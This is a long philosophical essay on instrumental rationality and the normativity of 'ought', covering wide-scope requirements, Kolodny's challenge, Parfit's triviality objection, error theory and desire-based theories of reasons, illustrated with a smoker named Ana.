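We can still get from the wide requirement to line 5 by adding a premise about Ana's end. Rippon imagines having a reason to intend to look after his teeth, which requires a visit to the dentist. He also has a wide-scope reason: to go to the dentist if he intends to look after his teeth. He can act on both reasons only by having the intention and going, so he has a reason to go, even if fear has made him give up the intention. Likewise, if Ana has reason to intend to live to see her grandchildren, she has reason to stop. But the added premise is normative, and once we have it, the argument no longer needs lines 1 and 2, because it doesn't matter whether she actually has the end.

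### Objections to the wide reading

The wide reading avoids implying that the ruler ought to intend his rival's murder only if he has another way to comply with the rule. Suppose he cannot give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires the murder. Intending the murder is then his only means of being coherent. If he ought to be coherent, the transmission principle implies that he ought to intend the murder.

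The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to reject the transmission principle, as critics already do because of the Professor Procrastinate case. The other, Michael Bratman's, is to say that the ruler no longer has a reason to be coherent. Bratman derives that reason from a reason to govern oneself, and he holds that a person who cannot revise an end cannot govern himself with respect to it. John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know that his end is fixed. He might reflect carefully and then decide on the murder, which looks like self-government.

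If Ana ought to stop because she cannot help caring about her grandchildren, then by the same reasoning the ruler has a duty to plan a murder.

Raz has a more general argument, which does not depend on fixed ends. He holds that if you have a reason to do one of two things, you have a reason to do each, though not to do both. So if the ruler has a reason to give up power or intend the murder, he has a reason to intend the murder.

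Rippon answers with a parallel case. Suppose we all have a reason to speak the language of whatever country we are in. Then someone in England has a reason to speak French if she is in France. This is logically equivalent to a reason to make it true that either she is not in France or she speaks French. By Raz's principle, she would have a reason to speak French in England.

Rippon traces the mistake to the English word "or". "You can have milk or lemon in your tea" normally means that you can have milk and that you can have lemon, though not both. The ruler's reason is only a reason to avoid a certain combination, and does not offer him options in this way. Raz could accept that the ruler has a reason to intend the murder and say that other considerations vastly outweigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result is then no longer a problem for the wide reading.

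Another objection is that the wide reading treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. Ana could comply by persuading herself that smoking is harmless, which seems much less rational than deciding to stop. Defenders of the wide reading answer that separate rules govern what we may base our beliefs on. If Ana bases her belief that smoking is harmless on her reluctance to stop, she breaks one of those rules, even though she has become coherent. This answer is plausible, because wishful thinking is irrational whether or not it removes an incoherence.

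Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, raises a further difficulty by comparing the requirement with a traffic law. In his example, the state of New York forbids drivers to turn right at a red light. A driver in New York who waits is complying with the law. A driver in Cairo is not complying with it, because it does not apply to her, and someone who drives out of New York escapes the law rather than obeying it. On the narrow reading, an agent who gives up an end likewise escapes the requirement. On the wide reading, she complies with it, so it must apply to every rational agent, whatever their ends. Schroeder finds it hard to see what could have jurisdiction over all of them.

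He grants that everyone can accept the wide reading in a weak sense, on which it means only that an incoherent person is not doing everything she rationally ought to do. But in that sense, someone who ought to post a letter also ought to either post it or burn it, because if she does neither, she is not doing everything she ought to do, even though burning it would satisfy no obligation.

Schroeder's alternative draws on Kant's idea that rational agents give laws to themselves. Each agent has jurisdiction only over herself. By adopting an end, she commits herself to the means she believes necessary, and she cancels the commitment by giving up the end. This makes the requirement less mysterious, but it does not rescue line 5, because Ana can release herself whenever she likes. There must also be limits on what an agent can require of himself, or the ruler will have bound himself to murder.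 Schroeder notes that Kant believed in such limits and held, for example, that nobody has the authority to require himself to lie. On Kant's view, those limits come from the categorical imperative, not from anyone's ends.

### Is there a reason to be coherent?

Even if the wide reading is correct, it is not obvious that anyone *ought*, in the authoritative sense, to be coherent. Niko Kolodny pressed this challenge in his 2005 article "Why Be Rational?"

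If coherent people generally do better, that might give Ana a reason to be *disposed* to be coherent, but a reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. Kolodny doubts that coherent people generally do better, since people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude. A reason to be coherent would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but the reasons for a belief are usually evidence that it is true, while the reasons for an intention are usually merits of the action.

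Perhaps incoherence always involves some other mistake, so no separate reason for coherence is needed. The ruler, for instance, ought not to intend to stay in power by such means. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a difficult case for this idea. Your reasons may allow you to go to the supermarket without requiring it, and you may only be able to get there by bike. Intending to go, believing that you must get on your bike to do so, and not intending to get on it may each involve no mistake on its own, but together they are irrational. Some defenders reply that once you intend to go, the intention itself changes your reasons. Kiesewetter's own reply is that keeping an intention you will not carry out tends to waste resources.

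Kolodny also tried to explain why coherence seems to matter even if there is no reason for it. On his account, when we tell people that rationality requires something, we point out what they already think they have conclusive reason to do. If Ana believes that she ought to stop, calling her irrational reminds her of that belief, which may be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of a woman who knows that she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry out that intention. She is defying her own judgement about her reasons, yet in one respect she seems less irrational than before.

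Raz thinks that incoherence shows only that a person's rational capacities are working poorly. It is generally good to have capacities that work well, just as it is good to have sharp eyesight, but that does not give anyone a reason to exercise them well on every occasion. If a man is stuck with an intention to kill his boss, there is nothing good about his pursuing it efficiently. Raz's view is right about the would-be murderer, but it does not explain why people who notice their own incoherence feel pressure to change something, or why we advise them to.

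Others have tried to meet Kolodny's challenge directly. Bratman argues that we have a reason to govern our own lives, and that each instance of incoherence is a failure to do so. Jonathan Way argues that incoherence wastes effort, because someone who intends an end but not the means keeps monitoring her progress towards something she will not achieve. Alex Worsnip suggests that we have reason to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when we deliberate. On his view, Ana can consider stopping or giving up on her grandchildren, but she should not consider keeping the end without intending the means.

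Way's reason is the easiest to believe in, but other considerations could outweigh a small waste of effort, whereas incoherence seems to break a requirement every time. Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to deliberate in the way he describes, which will not satisfy a reader who wanted to know why coherence matters. If any of these answers is right, Ana has a reason not to combine her present attitudes, but she could comply with it by giving up her aim of seeing her grandchildren.

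Some philosophers have also tried to reduce the requirement to rules about belief. If intending something involves believing one will do it, Ana believes she will see her grandchildren. She also believes she will see them only if she intends to stop. Consistent reasoning would lead her to believe that she intends to stop, which is false. This is a more careful version of Muehlhauser's reply to Sidgwick. But people can intend things they do not expect to do. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but does not believe he will, because he knows how absent-minded he is. Coherence still requires him to intend the necessary means, even though he lacks the belief in success that could explain why.

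### Achilles and the Tortoise

Perhaps the rule needs no further support, because nobody could reason about what to do without it. The argument for this borrows from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles offers him another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that as well and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles could add premises forever, because the Tortoise does not draw inferences from the ones he has.

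Suppose Ana never takes the means to any of her ends. Her friend persuades her to adopt another end, doing what instrumental rationality requires, but she takes no means to that end either. Convincing her of line 4 would not help if she accepted it and went on as before.

Peter Railton uses the comparison to answer someone who asks why she should be practically rational. If she is asking whether being rational would serve her ends, she already relies on instrumental rationality. If she then suggests that this rationality is merely an end she could drop, Railton answers, "No, on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours." Ralph Wedgwood replies that she can think of it as a capacity instead. A person can use a capacity all the time and still ask why she ought to use it. So Railton is right that the rule is not just another end, but this does not show that anyone has a reason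 to follow it.

James Dreier goes further. He argues that we cannot give reasons to someone who never reasons from ends to means, so anyone open to reasons must accept the rule. He takes this to support the view that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. But a condition for receiving reasons need not determine what the reasons are. Ana may need to understand English to follow her doctor's advice, but the advice is still about smoking. The original dialogue does not support limiting ultimate reasons to instrumental ones either, since the Tortoise may have good reason to believe the conclusion even though he refuses to infer it.

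The comparison is also limited because the Tortoise's first two premises already entail the conclusion, so Achilles did not need to add anything. The five-line argument does need line 4 or something like it, since lines 1 to 3 do not entail line 5. One could treat the rule as a way of reasoning instead of a premise. Ana would then move from her intention to see her grandchildren, and her belief about what that takes, to an intention to stop. But this reasoning ends in an intention and does not establish that she ought to stop. The poisoner reasons in the same way when he decides to buy poison.

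### Must reason require some ends?

In a 1997 article, Korsgaard argued that a rule about means cannot stand on its own. She was arguing against the Humean view that all of an agent's reasons depend on what the agent desires or values. As Hubin explains, she offers Humeans two ways to distinguish a person's ends from what the person actually does. They could say that the ends are what the person has *reason* to want, but that already subjects ends to rational assessment. Or they could say that the ends are what the person *really* wants. They then face the objection that Amelia's case left open, because they must add that the person ought to pursue those ends, and a rule about means does not contain that claim.

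Hubin thinks the underlying worry is about where reasons come from, and he sets it out as a conflict between three claims:

1. Practical reason supports something only because it serves the agent's ends.
2. Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. No end is rational or irrational in itself.

Together these claims imply that practical reason supports nothing. Ana has no reason to stop unless she has a reason to live to see her grandchildren, and according to the third claim, that end is neither rational nor irrational in itself. To avoid this conclusion, it seems a Humean must add that people ought to bring about their ends. That principle is not a rule about means, and it needs its own defence.

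Warren Quinn raised a similar doubt with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this gives the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin replies that valuing something is more than being disposed to act in a certain way. He recognises, however, that even if we added pleasure in the result and regret at missed opportunities, a critic could still ask why any of this gives the man a reason.

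Hubin rejects the second claim and explains why with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid if it is properly derived from a more basic law, but that chain must end somewhere. Hans Kelsen said that we presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart thought this was confused. For Hart, the basic rule of a legal system is neither valid nor invalid. It is in force because people accept it, and it is the test of whether the other rules are valid. In the same way, the standard metre bar in Paris was the test of whether other measurements were correct, so it made no sense to ask for proof that the bar was correct.

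On Hubin's view, an agent's ultimate ends play the same role as Hart's basic rule. They are facts about her psychology and are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. For an action, to be "rationally advisable" is just to stand in the right relation to those ends. So on this view, the norm of taking the means to one's ends neither has nor needs a deeper ground.

Rippon instead argues that Korsgaard's demand for reasons behind our ends depends on the assumption that reasons pass from ends to means. A wide-scope reason counts only against the combination of having an end and not taking the means to it, so it doesn't require a reason for the end. Rippon concludes that someone could conceivably have wide-scope reasons and no others, in which case rationality would be purely instrumental. This answers the objection that such a view is impossible, but leaves open whether people actually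 have these reasons.

Korsgaard herself holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to the means, so a person who refuses the means breaks a law she has given herself. R. Jay Wallace objects that people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in. Ana might see no good in her next cigarette and still go out to buy a packet. She can go about buying it sensibly or incompetently, even though she has not prescribed smoking to herself as something worth doing.

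Hubin's answer is the most complete defence of a purely instrumental view, but he acknowledges that it does not settle what to do. When he calls an action rationally advisable, he means only that it best promotes the agent's ends. Someone can recognise that she has a reason of this kind and still correctly regard it as unimportant to her decision, as she can with a legal reason. Hubin would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. If Ana values living to see her grandchildren above everything else, it is rationally advisable for her to stop smoking. If the ruler values power above everything else and can keep it only by killing his rival, it is rationally advisable for him to commit the murder, but Hubin can consistently urge him not to.

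## Could "ought" simply be "serves the agent's interests"?

A bolder proposal than Hubin's definition of "rationally advisable" equates the authoritative ought itself with serving the agent's interests. This turns line 4 of the five-line argument from a normative principle into an identity. On this view, the fact that Ana ought to stop smoking *just is* the fact that stopping is necessary for something in her interest, or "serves her interests" for short. "Interest" here has to mean what is good for her on balance.

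People who equate the two could have different claims in mind:

- **A claim about meaning.** "Ought to do" means "serves the agent's interests", as "bachelor" means "unmarried man".
- **A claim about the property.** The two phrases differ in meaning but pick out the same property, as "water" and "H₂O" pick out the same substance.
- **A proposal for reform.** Whatever "ought" means now, we would do better to use it to mean "serves the agent's interests".

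We can judge the proposal only by whether it would be worth adopting, because unlike the claims about meaning and about the property, it is neither true nor false.

### Moore's open question

Moore's best-known argument in *Principia Ethica* was against definitions of "good", but it applies equally to "ought":

1. If "ought" meant "serves the agent's interests", the question "This serves Ana's interests, but ought she to do it?" would mean the same as "This serves Ana's interests, but does it serve her interests?"
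2. Anyone who understands the question "This serves Ana's interests, but does it serve her interests?" knows that the answer is yes.
3. Someone can understand the question "This serves Ana's interests, but ought she to do it?" and be in real doubt about the answer.
4. So the two questions differ in meaning, and "ought" does not mean "serves the agent's interests".

Suppose that Ana can stop smoking only with a course of treatment, and can pay for it only with the money she has saved for her brother's operation. Suppose also that spending the money on the treatment would be better for her, even allowing for how much she cares about him. Someone could be certain of all this and still wonder whether she ought to have the treatment, whereas nobody who knows that Tom is a bachelor wonders in the same way whether he is unmarried.

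William Frankena objected in 1939 that the argument assumes what it should prove. Someone who accepts the definition will say that the question only seems open. A correct definition may also not be obvious. A child can use the word "circle" for years before learning that all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. So an open question is evidence against a definition, but not proof. Here the evidence is strong, because the child agrees as soon as someone explains the definition, whereas many people who have thought hard about "ought" and interests still find the question about Ana's treatment open.

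Moore's argument is much weaker against the claim about the property. Someone can understand both "water" and "H₂O" and still wonder whether the water in a glass is H₂O. The question is open because the words differ in meaning, yet water is H₂O. To reach a conclusion about properties, the argument would need the further premise that words with different meanings never pick out the same property, and the example of water gives us reason to doubt that. But thinking about words can't establish the claim about the property either. Chemists had to find evidence that water is H₂O, and anyone who equates "ought" with "serves the agent's interests" needs evidence of some kind too.

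### Railton's account of a person's good

The identity also needs an account of interests that doesn't already include an "ought". Naturalists about value try to provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, they hold that value is part of the familiar natural world and that we learn about it in broadly empirical ways.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with what people want. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about means and ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. (This can differ from what he wants for himself as Lonnie-Plus. He has no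 use for more information, for example, but Lonnie does.) Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Lonnie has what Railton calls an objective interest in them. For Railton, something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of theirs.

Lonnie-Plus is only a device for finding out what is good for Lonnie. The fluids are good for him because of facts that Lonnie-Plus would take into account, such as his dehydration and the effects of milk. An Ana-Plus who knew what was happening in Ana's lungs and how much Ana would enjoy her grandchildren would presumably want her to want to stop smoking.

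Railton also argues that objective interests help explain how people's wants change. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better, and after several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. If people often learn this way, what they pursue is some evidence of what is good for them, which gives line 2 modest support. But Railton warns that wants can differ from interests to any degree, and that people may never notice. Trial and error works poorly for smoking, for example, because a cigarette relieves a craving within minutes but does its damage over decades.

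Railton calls his definition a reforming one. He accepts that someone could agree a thing is an objective interest in his sense and still ask whether it is good for the person. In his view, nobody can close such questions, because definitions cannot be proved or disproved, though some of the questions are more disturbing than others. He judges a definition by whether the word can still be used to evaluate things and whether the definition helps to build good empirical theories. His own definition does fairly well on the first test. If Ana became vividly convinced that, knowing all the facts, she would want herself not to smoke, she would presumably count this against smoking, even if she still craved it.

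Railton does not equate "ought" with "serves the agent's interests". He defines moral rightness as what is rational from a point of view that considers everyone's interests impartially. He says it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if this served neither his existing ends nor his objective interests. He also allows that a rational person may have no reason to do what morality requires.

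Someone could still use his method to propose that we use "ought" for whatever serves the agent's objective interests. That would make oughts easy to study empirically, but it fits poorly with how we use the word now. People regularly tell each other that they ought to make some sacrifice, and under this proposal most of those remarks would be false.

### Parfit's triviality objection

Parfit argued that an identity of this kind would leave us with nothing worth saying about what we ought to do. His own example was the utilitarian view that we ought to maximise happiness. For Ana, the relevant claims are:

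- **The principle:** when an act serves an agent's interests, the agent ought to do it.
- **The identity:** for an act to serve an agent's interests is the same thing as for it to be what the agent ought to do.

The objection has two premises. The first is that the principle is a substantive normative claim, which might state a positive normative fact. The second is that the principle could not state such a fact if the identity were true. So the identity is false. Parfit called a normative fact "positive" if it attributes some *further* normative property to acts of a certain kind. If the identity were true, there would be no further property, and the principle would mean only that acts which serve an agent's interests serve that agent's interests.

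In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says that the identity would be important but negative news, because we would learn that there is no separate property of being what one ought to do. He denies that his objection was that the identity would be trivial, but he doubts that such news could help anyone to decide well. His target was the view he called soft naturalism, on which all facts are natural but we still need normative claims to guide us. The objection does not apply to a "hard" naturalist, who thinks we could restate everything in non-normative words.

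Naturalists usually answer with examples from science. The discovery that heat is molecular kinetic energy was not trivial, although it did not give hot objects a further property. Parfit replies that the comparison overlooks a difference between two properties. "Being hot", in the relevant sense, means having the property that has certain effects, such as melting solids and causing certain sensations. Scientists discovered that molecular energy is the property *that has* these effects, but it isn't the property *of having* them. Likewise, the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine.

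A naturalist could likewise claim to have discovered that serving the agent's interests *makes* an act what the agent ought to do. Parfit agrees that claims of this form are informative. But if this claim is true, the act has a second, normative property because it serves the agent's interests. The claim therefore restates line 4 as a normative principle, which the identity was supposed to replace.

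### Schroeder's reply

Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, denies that the triviality objection is valid. Its first premise requires only that the principle attribute *some* further normative property to the acts in question, not necessarily the property of being what the agent ought to do. If Parfit insists that it must be that property, he needs grounds, and Schroeder can find none except confidence that the identity is false, which the argument was meant to establish.

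Parfit answered that he had said only that the principle *might* state a positive fact. Schroeder replied with a parallel case. Suppose we know that Parfit spent last week in either Hawaii or Alaska, but not which. If he was in Alaska, he could not have been in Hawaii. For all we know, he might have been in Hawaii, but it does not follow that he was not in Alaska. Similarly, if we know only that the principle might state a positive fact, we can conclude only that the identity might be false.

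Schroeder also suggests that the further property could be that of being a weighty reason. On his view, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote what they desire. He thinks that people who say there is a reason to do something usually imply that the reason is fairly weighty. Being a weighty reason is a normative property, so a general claim about reasons can be positive in Parfit's sense even if the reduction is correct. Parfit had predicted that the objection would apply again to any such property. Schroeder answers that he explains weight in terms of reasons, so only reasons need to be reduced to something non-normative.

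The blog post *Cancelling Schroeder's "Implicature" Response to Parfit's Trivality Objection* (2015) points out that a speaker can cancel the implication of weight by saying that you have a reason to do whatever would fulfil one of your desires, but that the reason need not be weighty. This still seems to be a substantive normative claim, so the post is right that the implication can't be what makes such claims substantive. Schroeder's suggestion is also hard to adapt to the identity about Ana, since a claim about what she ought to do already takes account of how weighty her reasons are. But neither point affects his first reply, that the objection is either invalid or assumes its conclusion.

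Railton has another answer, which Sepielli summarises in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of a book of essays on Parfit. Some concepts come with what Railton calls a "job description". For heat, it includes melting solids and producing certain sensations. For "most reason to do", it includes a privileged role in deliberation and some clear cases that any candidate must fit. A normative claim can then be substantive by implying that only things with certain natural properties do the job. Parfit would say that the property that does a job still differs from the property of doing it. Even if Railton is right, someone must still show that "serves the agent's interests" does the job of "ought". Ana's deliberation about her brother's operation suggests that it doesn't, since she may well treat his need as relevant apart from any benefit to her.

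Sepielli reports that most philosophers reject the triviality objection. He agrees with them but offers a sympathetic reading of it. Parfit feared that nothing would matter in a world of purely natural facts. If that fear is reasonable, calling some of those facts "normative" adds nothing to the world that could relieve it.

### Are normative facts too different from natural ones?

Parfit has a separate objection, which is that the fact that we ought to do something could not be a psychological or causal fact. He thought this as impossible as the identities he rejected in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote, "Rivers could not be sonnets, experiences could not be stones." In his view, anyone who understands the concepts should be able to see this without investigation.

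If someone in a burning building will die unless she jumps, that is a natural fact. It is a normative truth that this fact gives her a reason to jump. In *Normativity*, Parfit credits naturalists with seeing that there are normative truths, but thinks they confuse these truths with the natural facts that have normative importance. He concedes that nobody can helpfully explain what normativity is in other terms, and compares it in this respect to time and logical necessity.

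This objection will not persuade someone who doesn't already find the two kinds of fact so different. Heat and motion seem different too, yet heat is a form of motion. Nathan Howard and Nicholas Laskowski argue in *The World is Not Enough* (2019) that critics have dismissed the objection too quickly and that it poses a serious threat to reductive views. *What Normativity Cannot Be* (2020) argues that, for the objection to work, normative concepts would have to reveal the nature of the properties they are about. Our ordinary concept of water does not do this, so chemists could discover what water was. If the concept "ought" did reveal the nature of its property, we could tell by reflection that it was not a matter of serving interests. The article calls the assumption that normative concepts do this highly controversial. Without some such assumption, the objection gives naturalists little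 reason to change their minds.

Parfit later moved closer to some naturalists. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he had earlier held that nothing would matter unless naturalism was fundamentally mistaken. By 2017 he believed that he and the naturalist David Copp had resolved their main disagreement. On Copp's view, "this act will undermine the general welfare" and "this act will be wrong" could describe the same state of affairs but express different truths, and someone without the concept of wrongness would be missing something. Parfit was content with this view because it allowed for truths that are not natural facts.

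How finely we distinguish properties therefore matters. Parfit's example is the number 2, which is both the only even prime number and the positive square root of 4. Being the only even prime and being the positive square root of 4 are one property in a coarse sense, because they necessarily belong to exactly the same things, but two in a finer sense, because to be one is not to be the other. In the coarse sense, the identity about Ana means only that what serves an agent's interests and what the agent ought to do necessarily coincide. To know that, we would already have to know that line 4 and its converse are true.

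### Could there be no authoritative oughts at all?

If "ought" were simply "serves the agent's interests", many claims about what an agent authoritatively ought to do would be true. Error theorists agree with Parfit that such claims require more than any natural fact could supply, but they conclude that all such claims are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes error theorists as holding that there are no moral facts of any kind.

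J. L. Mackie's classic *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) argues that ordinary moral judgements claim to report requirements that are part of the world and bind us whatever we want. Mackie called such requirements "queer" because they would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He accepted oughts that are relative to an end, and judgements that apply an agreed standard, such as those made at sheepdog trials.

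Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), compares moral terms with the Polynesian word "tapu", which implied that a thing carried a kind of pollution. Someone who doesn't believe in the pollution should say that nothing is tapu. We could redefine the word to mean "forbidden by local custom", and then some things would be tapu, but we would be talking about something else. Joyce thinks the error is confined to moral claims, and he accepts that people have reasons relative to their own ends. Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) extends the error to claims about any reason that doesn't reduce to what some end, rule or role requires. On a view like Olson's, there are no authoritative oughts, but end-relative oughts are unobjectionable because they involve no authoritative demand.

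Such an error theorist and a reductionist who accepts the identity can agree about everything in Ana's life and body. The table shows where they disagree and adds Parfit's position.

| | Reductionist | Error theorist | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking serves Ana's interests | true | true | true |
| In order to see her grandchildren, she ought to stop | true | true | true |
| She ought, authoritatively, to stop | true | false | could be true |
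| What the authoritative claim attributes to stopping | serving her interests | a further property that nothing has | a further property that some acts have |

This disagreement is about what "ought" means, so no scan of Ana's lungs or study of her happiness could settle it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in *Moral Realism* (2014) that one person may think an account explains moral facts nicely while another thinks it changes the subject completely. Muehlhauser met this reaction when he translated "ought" into predictions about means and ends. One critic told him that he was an error theorist, because a link between means and ends was nothing like what the critic meant by "normative". Muehlhauser answered that he was not sure what the critic meant, and that he would rather avoid moral vocabulary.

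When part of a word's meaning turns out to be mistaken, we sometimes revise the meaning and sometimes conclude that the word refers to nothing. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they had split the atom. But historians do not say that witches existed merely because there were women whose neighbours feared them. The choice depends on whether the part of the meaning we would have to give up was essential to our use of the word. For the authoritative "ought", that part is the idea that it settles what an agent really has reason to do. A reductionist therefore has to show that serving an agent's interests can settle this, and an error theorist has to show that nothing can.

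### An argument that rests on the identity

If the identity is true, we can rewrite the five-line argument like this:

1. Living to see her grandchildren is in Ana's interest.
2. Stopping smoking is necessary for that.
3. For an agent to be such that she ought to do something just is for it to be necessary for something in her interest.
4. So Ana ought to stop smoking.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't violate Hume's law, because "ought" already appears in the third premise. What Ana's behaviour tends towards now matters only as evidence of what is good for her. On an account of interests like Railton's, her doctor and people who know her well can assess the first two premises.

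The rest of the argument depends on the identity, which has the same implications as the principle it replaced. If the treatment is necessary for what is best for Ana, the identity implies that she ought to have it, whatever happens to her brother. Schroeder distinguishes "flamboyant" reductionists, who will give up compelling normative beliefs to save a reduction, from "conservative" ones like himself, who would give up the reduction first. By the conservative standard, someone who is more confident that Ana ought to pay for the operation than that "ought" is a matter of her interests should reject this identity and look for another.

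## Do an agent's desires or interests give it reasons by themselves?

Someone who rejects that identity can still accept line 4 as a normative principle. But if "interest" means what the agent wants, line 4 is too strong, as the example of Ana's cigarettes showed. Defenders of the principle therefore usually claim only that if an agent wants E, and doing M would help bring E about, the agent has a reason to do M. What Ana ought to do then depends on which of her reasons are weightier.

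A desire-based theory holds that *all* reasons for action depend on desires. This claim neither entails nor follows from the claim that every desire gives a reason. Someone might think that every desire gives a reason but that promises do too, whatever one wants, or that every reason depends on a desire but some desires give no reasons. The five-line argument needs the claim that desires give reasons. It also helps the argument if nothing else gives reasons, because a reason independent of Ana's desires might outweigh the ones that came from them.

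Ventham (2023) lists several attractions of the desire-based theory in *Morality Without Categoricity*. The theory explains where a reason gets its force and why it applies to one person and not another, and it relies only on ordinary psychology. It also distinguishes reasoning with people, which appeals to something they care about, from merely restraining them. Ventham uses "desire" broadly, to include wants a person is not currently feeling. In this sense, Ana wants to see her grandchildren even when she is thinking only about her next cigarette.

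### Williams on what could move the agent

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for tying reasons to motives in his 1979 essay "Internal and External Reasons". He begins with a model on which a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of her desires. He calls it "sub-Humean", because Hume's own views were more complicated, and thinks it too simple. In his example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin wants to drink what is in the bottle but has no reason to.

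On Williams's revised view, a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. Those motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires in the narrow sense. In deliberating, she might look for means to her ends, work out how to fit two aims into one day, or imagine an outcome vividly and find that she no longer wants it.

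Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to help explain what she does. If she reasons correctly from everything she cares about and remains unmoved, it is hard to see how the supposed reason could ever explain anything she does, or what she is failing to notice. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound reasoning would change that, Williams thinks the family are wrong. Similarly, he would say that we can call a man who treats his wife badly selfish and brutal, but that if no reasoning would move him, we cannot truly say he has a reason to be kinder.

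Strandberg (2022), in *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, sets out an argument of this kind in a way that shows where people disagree:

- An agent has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to want to do it.
- What it would be rational for her to want depends on what she already wants.
- So what she has reason to do depends on what she already wants.

Almost everyone can accept the first premise, because it leaves open what rationality involves. The second is more controversial. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, many of Williams's opponents agree that reflecting on a reason must be able to move the person who has it, but deny that the reflection has to start from an existing motive. When Ana reads a lung scan, the evidence can give her a new belief without any prior desire to believe it, and perhaps recognising a reason can give her a new motive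 in the same way. Williams's argument challenges these opponents to explain what an unmoved person has got wrong, but it does not refute them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that sound deliberation could connect each of an agent's reasons to the agent's motives. It does not show that every desire gives a reason, which line 4 requires.

### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

*Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder, 2010) gives a different argument, based on an ordinary case. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. Both are invited to a party tonight where there will be dancing. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the two men differ only in what they like or care about. So Ronnie's psychology must help to explain his reason. Schroeder defines the desire-based theory as the claim that all reasons have the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's.

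On Schroeder's account, Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, not that he has a desire. His desire is a background condition that makes the dancing a reason for him. Schroeder also denies that Ronnie has a more basic reason to satisfy his desires, because that reason could not itself depend on a desire and so would be an exception to the theory. He holds that having a reason simply consists in having the right sort of psychology. This gives him an answer to Korsgaard's complaint that a Humean must add a rule that people ought to pursue their ends, although the answer depends on whether his reduction of reasons to facts about desires succeeds.

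T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher who rejects desire-based theories, doubts that desires ultimately explain the difference between the two men. The explanation may instead be that Ronnie will enjoy the party and Bradley won't. If a hypnotist gave Bradley an urge to dance but he would still hate every minute, he would want to go, yet it is far from clear that he would have a reason to. If he had none, the original case would support a principle about enjoyment rather than desire. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that even if desires explain some reasons, it does not follow that they explain all of them.

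### Agony, future Tuesdays and Caligula

Parfit thought that desire-based theories leave out some of our reasons. In *On What Matters*, he asks us to imagine knowing that some future event would put us in agony. We have deliberated ideally, with all the relevant facts, and still have no desire to avoid the agony. It also wouldn't frustrate any other present desire. A desire-based theory then implies that we have no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought we obviously do, so he concluded that the theory is false.

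One reply is that agony is hard to separate from desire. In *Subjective Normativity*, Ventham (2018) argues that an experience is unpleasant only because the person having it has a certain kind of desire for it to stop. This is plausible, since some patients on morphine report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, and few people would call that agony. But the desire Ventham describes occurs during the agony, whereas Parfit's example concerns what someone wants beforehand. Parfit agreed that pain is bad because we dislike it, but he distinguished disliking a sensation while it lasts from wanting in advance not to have it. To answer him, we must add that a desire someone will have later can give her a reason now.

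His earlier example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises the same difficulty. A man cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. His indifference does not come from any false belief about Tuesdays.

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that such a man need not be making a mistake, and she distinguishes two versions of the case. In the first, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his choice. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict, since on Monday he may have to plot to make sure he suffers on Tuesday. In the second, he is indifferent to his pain on the Tuesday itself. If Ventham is right about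 unpleasantness, he is then not really in agony, and his choice looks much less foolish. The first version remains troubling because it seems wrong for him to disregard what he knows he will want.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a harder case for desire-based theories, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose desires are perfectly coherent. These theories imply that he has reason to torture people and no reason to stop.

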